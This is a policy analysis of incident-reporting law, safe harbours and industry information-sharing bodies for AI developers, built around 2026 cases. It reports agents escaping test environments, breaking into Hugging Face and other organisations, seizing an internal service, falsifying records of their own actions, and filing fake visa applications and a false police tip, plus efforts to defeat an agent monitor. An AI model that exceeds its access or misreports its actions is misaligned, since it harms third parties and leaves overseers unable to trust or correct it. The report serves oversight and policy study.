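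INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission copies of its reports on events at power plants, on condition that the commission did not release them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for them in 1984. Under the test that courts then used, the commission could withhold commercial information if releasing it would make such information harder to obtain in future or would do substantial competitive harm to its supplier. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information companies had to provide. For information they gave voluntarily, the court adopted a test that was easier to meet, which let an agency withhold information that the supplier would not customarily release to the public.

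The ruling gave companies a reason to volunteer information. An incident report that a developer sent to an agency voluntarily would have had stronger protection from disclosure than the same report sent because a rule required it. Critics objected that an agency could avoid scrutiny by requesting information that it had the power to demand. The majority replied that the Freedom of Information Act does not oblige agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible.

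The Supreme Court reduced this advantage in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each shop received from its food assistance programme. The Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

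After *Argus Leader*, a compulsory report can be about as well protected as a voluntary one, so a company has less to gain from volunteering than it did before. Neither kind is fully protected, because the information must still be commercial or financial, and an account of an agent's behaviour may not always qualify. Since 2016, an agency can also withhold a record under the exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. A company that wants certainty would need a law that specifically exempts incident reports, as the 2005 and 2015 acts do for the information they cover.

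### Does protection hide fault from victims?

Every rule that keeps a report out of court takes evidence away from someone who may have a good claim. A patient given ten times the intended dose, for example, would want to know that two nurses had nearly made the same mistake the month before, because it suggests the hospital knew about the danger. Florida's voters evidently thought patients should have such information.

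The usual reply is that a privilege covers the report but not the facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a case about lawyers' confidential conversations with a company's employees, the Supreme Court said that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. The 2005 act works similarly. The patient's lawyer can still read the medical record, examine the pump and question the nurse under oath. The patient is then no worse off than if the hospital had never analysed the error, and without the privilege it might not have.

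This reply is convincing for the overdose, which is in the medical record. It is weaker for the two near misses, which harmed nobody and so may not be in any patient's record. A lawyer would have to know enough to ask about them. The reply also assumes that victims know something went wrong. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, and the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. Keeping the facts open would not help victims who had not been told, though a privilege would do little harm to those who had been told what happened and could obtain the logs.

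A law could meet much of this objection by protecting a developer's analysis only if the developer had promptly told those affected and kept the original logs. Developers might fear that telling them would invite lawsuits, but one hospital system's experience gives some reason to doubt it. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.8. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. In addition, a developer whose agent has deleted another company's records would face a richer and angrier claimant than most hospitals do.

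## What must AI developers report by law, and what protects them when they do?

The law requires AI developers to report very few incidents, and no AI law gives their reports the protection in court that American hospitals' reports have had since 2005. California and the European Union already require some reports, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. No US federal law clearly covers an AI system that escapes from a test. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident.

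The table compares the main rules. Its last column covers a planned federal rule on cyberattacks, which is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Illinois's SB 315 has the same deadline as New York's RAISE Act and essentially the same definition of an incident.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Planned federal cyber rule |
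|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Probably early 2027 |
| Trigger | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe involving a frontier model | Essentially the same as California's | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector |
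| Deadline | Act: without undue delay; code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |
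| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests | Trade secrets exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests and inadmissible in court |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No set fine; a subpoena, then a court order |
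| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California | No |
| Training and testing | Unclear for unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Only if the company's own systems suffer |

### What California and Europe count

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and death or injury results.
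- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The rule on deception applies even if no one is harmed, so California already requires developers to report one narrow type of near miss.

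California's reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it in a short, plain statement and indicates whether it involved internal use of a model.

The EU's code of practice asks for much more. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it agree to describe the chain of events behind a serious incident, analyse its root cause and report any related near misses they have noticed. The AI Office should therefore hear about these near misses too late to help prevent the incident, though they can still help explain it.

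### The Hugging Face case under each rule

According to GovAI, California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to applying, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions during a test of hacking skill that was not designed to provoke deception. But that rule also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

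OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, since it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach. If the code applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, counting from the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face.

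The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. The AI Office's investigation suggests that someone there read OpenAI's report closely. But other developers have now seen that a report the law may not have required can prompt an investigation, which gives them a reason to stay silent when the law is unclear.

The planned federal rule would put the duty to report on the company that suffers an attack, so Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in, depending on its size, but OpenAI would not have. OpenAI might have had to report an earlier event, when its agents took control of one of its own internal services on 5 July, but only if the effects were substantial.

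Criminal law would probably not have forced disclosure either. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to provide when agents act by themselves. They add that most of the attacks reported so far did not expose personal data, so data breach laws would often not have applied.

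### What a report is safe from

California offers developers only one of the four protections that hospitals and companies have sought elsewhere. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it does not make them privileged in court, bar regulators from using them or give the sender immunity from lawsuits. The EU requires officials to keep confidential information secret, but they can still use it to enforce the AI Act.

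California gives developers' staff more protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who manage the most serious risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let these employees report internally and anonymously, and must update them monthly on the company's response. These protections could help an engineer whose manager ignores a frightening result, but they would probably not have helped the OpenAI staff who missed the significance of the May warning.

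### The White House: from a demand to an offer of relief

The federal government began with voluntary arrangements. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) describes an order by President Trump in June that set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the resulting framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models caused before release. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, and companies that had taken part in the discussions were working largely from memory, which would make it hard to train staff to follow the rules.

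On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to controls meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also agreed to audits, but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that they do not have to publish the results.

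In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan reports. They also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the Force did not indicate how it would monitor compliance.

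Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, described a process for companies and agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses. The task force was considering making reports compulsory. Clayton wanted "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, but he told them that if their product hacks a website, "you are responsible". The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they should arrive in February 2027.

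Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, said officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check the auditors' findings and pursue enforcement. This could make it riskier for companies to leave incidents unreported, provided the auditors look at test logs as well as written policies.

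The Super Intelligence Force is a poor candidate to receive incident reports as a third party. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue AI companies over unsafe products. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise AI enforcement, write guidance on prosecutions and communicate directly with the Force (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). AI developers have much the same reasons to be wary of the Force as pilots had to be wary of the FAA.

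CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has more experience working with companies that suffer attacks, but it is not part of the Force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) cites experts who think the Force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

At a meeting on 12 November, the Force discussed relief from penalties. Accounts differ on who would benefit:

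- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones.
- LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the relief as covering AI companies whose models carry out attacks.
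- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as covering companies that suffer attacks because AI overwhelmed their defences.
- CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* separates two topics: national standards for AI developers to report incidents, and ways for critical infrastructure operators to come forward without fear of legal consequences.

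Geller quotes the Force as referring to organisations that recently "had reasonable protections in place". That phrase fits victims better than a developer whose agent attacked someone, so the Force probably wanted to protect a hacked bank or power company, though it may have had both groups in mind. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the government did not explain whether reporting would be voluntary, or whether the new protection would replace or extend the 2015 act on sharing cyber threat information.

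### What may rivals tell each other?

A developer that warns a competitor directly must also consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors can break it by exchanging information that helps them coordinate prices, output or business plans. Courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, so a warning about an escaped agent is not illegal in itself. But private claimants who win can recover three times their losses, which makes company lawyers cautious.

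In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that such information is usually technical, improves security and reveals little about prices or business plans. However, the statement only describes how the two agencies would approach a case. It does not create an exemption or bind courts, state attorneys general or private claimants.

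The 2015 act does create an exemption, but only for technical information about cyber threats. How much it or the 2014 statement would help an AI developer depends on what the developer wants to tell its rivals. Three additions to the earlier invented message show the difference:

> Agents can misuse copied staff accounts, and here is how to check for it.

> We will not release this agent before June.

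> None of us should release agents of this kind before the autumn.

The advice about accounts is technical and fits the reasoning of the 2014 statement well. The sentence about June reveals a product plan, which competitors normally keep from each other. If rivals agreed to the proposal about the autumn, they would be limiting competition, and a good motive might not be a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition made buildings less safe.

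Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by limiting who sees a report and what they use it for. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, so a company should not pass a rival's report to its product planners. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned arrangement. They have less general guidance than before, because the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

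Legal uncertainty can still discourage companies from reporting. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, warns that companies will hesitate to give Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, information about software flaws and model behaviour if doing so raises liability or antitrust concerns. Antitrust law is a weak reason not to warn a rival about a faulty test environment, though it is a serious obstacle to a private agreement to slow down AI development.

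### Should near misses be compulsory?

GovAI, a research organisation, argued in September 2026 that existing rules do not reliably bring incidents to light or spread their lessons. It made seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
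4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so and share the lessons across the industry.

Better tracing and record-keeping would make reporting depend less on goodwill. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, and Anthropic found its older incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. Independent investigations would also help, since METR visited OpenAI on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. The final recommendation addresses a problem auditors found in hospitals, which often recorded harm and then changed nothing.

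The dispute is mainly about near misses. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a law had required developers to report any agent that reached the internet or took control of a system without permission. The table shows when OpenAI's reports would have been due if each deadline had been counted from when its staff saw the warning sign. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Warning sign | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
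|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents reach the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alarm | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find that agents control an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |

All three reports would have been due before the attack under New York's deadline, but only the first under California's. This is a strong argument for covering near misses and for short deadlines. Such rules might still not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's staff would have had to recognise the events as reportable, and an official would have had to understand the reports and act within days.

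The Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary channels for near misses, warns that broad reporting duties could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. It also warns that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, which the hospital audits support. The number of reports seems manageable if the law covers only specified events, such as an agent gaining access to an outside system. Anthropic found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts. If the law covered every "concerning" output, the Forum would probably be right about the volume.

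The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a developer has already found the root cause. Existing rules largely avoid this problem. California lets developers amend their reports, while the EU's code asks for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Perhaps a first report should leave out causes. Anthropic had to withdraw the reassuring explanation in its July post, but its basic account of what happened was still useful.

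The Forum's most important objection is that sharing could trigger a duty to report. In California, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer discovers an incident, whether or not it has told a rival. But a message to a rival is evidence of what the developer knew and when. If the law covered near misses, many more messages could be evidence, and lawyers would want to review them all. GovAI's first recommendation could therefore reduce sharing between rivals unless it was adopted with something like the sixth.

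Evidence from other industries is mixed. Pilots reported little to the FAA when it collected the reports itself, which supports the Forum's view. Nuclear utilities had to report many events to their regulator and still dealt with INPO, which supports GovAI's, although INPO's inspectors did not depend on what utilities chose to tell them. A broad duty to report to a neutral body might work even if the same duty to report to an enforcer would fail.

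### What would a safe harbour have to remove?

A safe harbour gives a developer a reason to report only if it removes a penalty that the developer fears. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small for this. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and legal fees, it would save money by staying silent, even if the authorities were certain to find out. In the EU, a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Even a 0.7% chance of that maximum would outweigh the $10 million, though actual fines may be much lower. A developer risks no penalty for failing to report an incident that the law does not cover.

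Developers have more to fear from private lawsuits, state attorneys general and European regulators than from federal agencies. A White House recommendation to federal agencies does not bind these other parties, so Alabama's attorney general could continue investigating OpenAI. Congress could protect reports in state and private cases, as it did for hospitals in 2005, but Congress could not stop the EU's AI Office from using what a developer told the office.

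Another weakness of the relief Geller describes is that it depends on how a company suffered an attack, not on whether the company reported it. A company that expects leniency either way gains nothing by reporting. A safe harbour for AI developers would need to require a prompt report, as the FAA's waiver for pilots does.

A 12-month limit could discourage reporting, because a developer that reports in the eleventh month would want to know that an agency could not use the report in the thirteenth. Reports of near collisions fell sharply when the FAA withdrew pilots' immunity. The Force threatened AI companies in October and discussed relief in November, so their lawyers may doubt that its next position will last. A trial scheme could reduce this problem by permanently protecting every report made during the trial, even if the government later ended the scheme.

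Treating harm and near misses differently could settle much of the dispute over safe harbours. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, regulators can question the company and examine those systems, so they can often prove a case without the developer's report. The public therefore loses little if regulators promise not to use the report against the developer, whereas a waiver of all penalties would be hard to defend to the victim. After a near miss, the report may be the only evidence, so the same promise would give the developer something close to immunity. But nobody has been harmed, and the public gets a warning it would not otherwise have had.

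## How far are the new bodies for AI developers built for candour?

AI developers have one working channel for warning each other and plans for two more. None yet makes it safe for a developer to admit its own mistakes, or makes others likely to notice if it doesn't report them. The Frontier Model Forum's six members have exchanged information since 2025, mainly about dangerous capabilities and attacks on their models. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed by a group of technology companies, would cover a developer's own failures, but it was still a draft in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write rules for incident reports. By early December they had not announced its launch.

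### What the Forum's members share

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections of their agreement, and every member had signed it by March 2025. In the meantime, the Forum practised on easier material by helping Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen.

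The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy |

The Frontier Model Forum lets members use the information they receive for nine listed purposes, all connected with safety or security. A member may use a rival's warning to test its own models, improve its safeguards or look for the same weakness in its own systems, but not to plan a product. The restriction gives the sender some protection, but it is hard to enforce because engineers can't forget what they have read.

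In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it called the first year's results promising and said they had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

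The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public updates between March 2025 and May 2026, and none of them includes the number of warnings members sent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one company sends nearly everything. The Forum has good reasons to keep the warnings themselves confidential, but it could publish totals, as NASA does for pilots' reports.

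### Would a developer's own mistake count?

The Forum's categories would cover part of the long message in the invented case, where an agent shut down a partner's servers. An agent that misuses a copied staff account arguably has a weakness that compromises its intended function, and its behaviour may be evidence about model autonomy. But none of the categories mentions what a developer's staff did. The sender could follow the agreement and still leave out the warning its staff dismissed in February and the monitoring that raised no alarm.

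Anthropic's break-ins are a real example of the same difficulty. Other developers urgently needed to know about a fault in one supplier's test environments, which was neither a flaw in a model nor a threat from an attacker. Anthropic might have been able to describe the fault as a matter of offensive hacking capability, but a cautious lawyer could easily have concluded that the agreement didn't cover it.

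This gap matters because the Forum wants companies to share most near misses voluntarily, and its agreement is the main voluntary channel between frontier developers. If the law doesn't require a report and the agreement doesn't clearly cover one, a near miss caused by a developer's own carelessness may go unreported.

The Forum argues that a narrow scope makes sharing more useful because it brings together the teams that work on a particular risk and spares them many warnings they can't use. The Forum also warns that a vague mandate can lead to too little sharing, because nobody knows who should receive or act on a given kind of information. These arguments have some merit. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable.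 If the companies forwarded all of these to one another, the serious ones would be easy to miss.

A narrow scope can still include the developer's own failures. Members could add a fourth category for cases in which an agent reached an outside system without permission, with a short account of why the developer's controls failed. This would be more specific than "capabilities of concern". A better argument for leaving it out is that companies need to get used to sharing easier things first. According to the Forum's brief, sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. A year of exchanging jailbreaks may have helped members learn how the others handle sensitive information.

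Developers have reportedly also shared information about outsiders who copy their models, for example by distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Rivals can be candid about copying more easily than about almost any other subject, because the company reporting it is the victim, copiers threaten all the companies, and each company gains if the others block the same accounts. A developer whose agent has broken into another company's servers has none of these reasons to speak. Successful cooperation against copying would show that the channel works, but it would be weak evidence that members would use it to report their own failures.

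### SAFE would ask about staff as well as models

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, presented the draft for SAFE in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, so the victim of the July attack helped design the response. None of these five companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

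Companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially. SAFE would notify the organisations affected, look for recurring failures and turn them into advice that others could apply and check, such as tests or rules for detecting an attack.

SAFE's reviews would cover monitoring, human operations and suppliers as well as models and safeguards, so SAFE suits the invented case much better than the Forum's agreement does. Reviewers could ask why an engineer closed the February ticket as a fluke, and in Anthropic's case they could ask about the supplier's test environments.

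The draft also includes deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have to share information within set periods, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. If the same limit had applied to everyone affected by the incidents of 2026, counting from when the developer knew, the results would have been mixed:

| Case | Time from discovery to telling those affected | Within 72 hours? |
|---|---|---|
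| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Same day | Yes |
| Anthropic and three organisations | About 3 days | Just about |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | 9 days | No |
| OpenAI and the Australian government | About 30 days | No |

A limit of this kind would have made the biggest difference in the Australian case, though it would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the false police tip. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that companies would have to keep detailed records of what went wrong, which would at least make a later search possible.

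Those records also put the company at legal risk. NASA destroys pilots' original reports, but a company in SAFE would keep a detailed account of its own failure, which an opponent in court could demand. The Linux Foundation's announcement mentions no legal protection and says that SAFE would respect existing legal and regulatory obligations. As the Comair case showed, a private promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a court. A developer's lawyers would probably advise it to report only what it would be willing to see in a lawsuit.

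The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance, so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. It is well placed to host such a body because it neither regulates AI developers nor trains frontier models. The organisations around it are less neutral. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Nvidia sells chips to the developers whose failures it might hear about. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI". OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, and they might hesitate to report their worst mistakes to a coalition that campaigns for openness, even though the draft promises to treat open and proprietary systems equally.

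By August, more than 120 organisations had joined the coalition. In early September, the Alliance was still inviting comments on the SAFE proposal on its website. A large membership would help spread warnings, but candour between frontier developers depends on whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would send reports.

### A regulator run by the developers

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on a different body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms and is funded by them. According to the Cato Institute (2026), FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and discipline or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA, and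 they must report their own serious violations within 30 days of concluding that they have committed one.

Proposals to apply this model to AI at first called for public supervision. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls suggesting a federally supervised body in April 2026 and says that Google adopted the structure in June. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a similar framework that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July.

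OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the standards authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

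李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's report, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set standards for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. Stan adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

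If the authority can fine or expel members, companies have a reason to obey its reporting standards, but it also becomes the kind of body that pilots avoided reporting to in 1975. Without those powers, it may end up like the early Responsible Care programme, whose members could join and then do little. FINRA can enforce its rules partly because firms can't easily leave and a federal agency backs it. An AI developer could leave a purely private authority if it disliked a ruling.

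The authority could avoid some of this conflict by enforcing a duty to report serious incidents while a separate body received reports of near misses and promised not to disclose who sent them. SAFE or the Forum might be that body. The electricity industry's ISAC already has a similar separation. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the working group has considered this.

The choice of leaders could also affect whether companies trust the authority with bad news. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. 李 names Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible scientific adviser, but notes that the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list. An adviser from METR would give the authority credibility, but would also make it harder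 to regard METR as an independent check on the authority's founders.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from it. Meta may stay out as well. Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the working group did not expect to include Meta in its first round of evaluations. The authority might therefore start with only three members.

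Another set of AI companies has agreed to give early warnings when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six others made this promise in a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic take part in the Forum, the planned authority and the Paris call. A developer outside all three, such as Thinking Machines, would hear about a rival's near miss only if somebody published it or told the developer privately.

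李 quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that such groups solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation. That doubt seems fair, because the Forum's agreement, SAFE and the authority overlap a lot on paper, and little is known about what any of them would do with a report that embarrassed its sender.

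### Who would notice an omission?

A body that relies only on what developers report can't tell whether they have left something out. To find omissions, rivals could test each other's models, or outsiders could work inside the companies and look at their records.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on some of the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic reported that some of OpenAI's models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions. Both companies let a competitor criticise them in public, which is some evidence of trust, although anyone could have tested the same models.

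The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a further agreement. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relies on a summary of other coverage, and the explanations he gives for the failure are his own.

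He suggests that a tester would learn where a rival's model was weak and could use the model's answers for distillation. Forum members are all on the same side when they exchange information about outside copiers, but in cross-testing the possible copier is another member.

Ehsan also points to liability. If a rival warned a developer about a fault and the developer released the model anyway, the warning would be evidence that the developer knew the risk. Elon Musk, who supports cross-testing, said the liability would be "enormous". The public might welcome that, since a company that ignores a written warning arguably should be liable, but it gives each company a reason not to ask for the test. Ehsan concludes that a rule for all developers would work better than a voluntary deal, because no developer could avoid the evidence by refusing to take part.

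Even successful cross-testing would give little evidence of whether a developer reports its incidents. In the invented case, a rival's engineers might discover that the agent misused copied accounts, but they would never see the ticket that the developer's staff had closed in February. Two companies that test each other may also be lenient, because each knows that the other will test its model next.

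Outsiders who work inside a developer can see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The pilot assessed the risk that agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, and did not search for past incidents. One of Anthropic's models had broken into an organisation's systems in January, a few weeks before the pilot began, and Anthropic found out only in August. An evaluator checking a company's candour needs access to old logs and internal tickets as well as the latest model.

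More recent work comes closer to this. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Testing the monitoring may improve candour more than checking the wording of reports, since the longest delays of 2026 came before the developers knew they had anything to report.

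In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings independently. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that as late as 5 October the two companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said that firms it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

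Anthropic's distinction between evaluators with and without a record follows the same logic as much of the research on trust, since a company has less reason to fear an evaluator it already knows. But it also means the public must wait longest for evaluators without a record to become independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which Accenture owns. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could block the first reports from someone working permanently inside a frontier developer.

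The companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. They have discussed having staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from carrying lessons between companies, which is one of the most useful things INPO's visiting inspectors do. Engineers may also be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is watching.

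More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for broad access, protection from retaliation and control over their findings. For now, developers choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Evaluators can still find things a developer would not have volunteered, but they are in a weaker position than an inspector the developer has to let in.

### How anonymous can one of six companies be?

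Removing the sender's name from a report would protect one of six companies far less than it protects a pilot.

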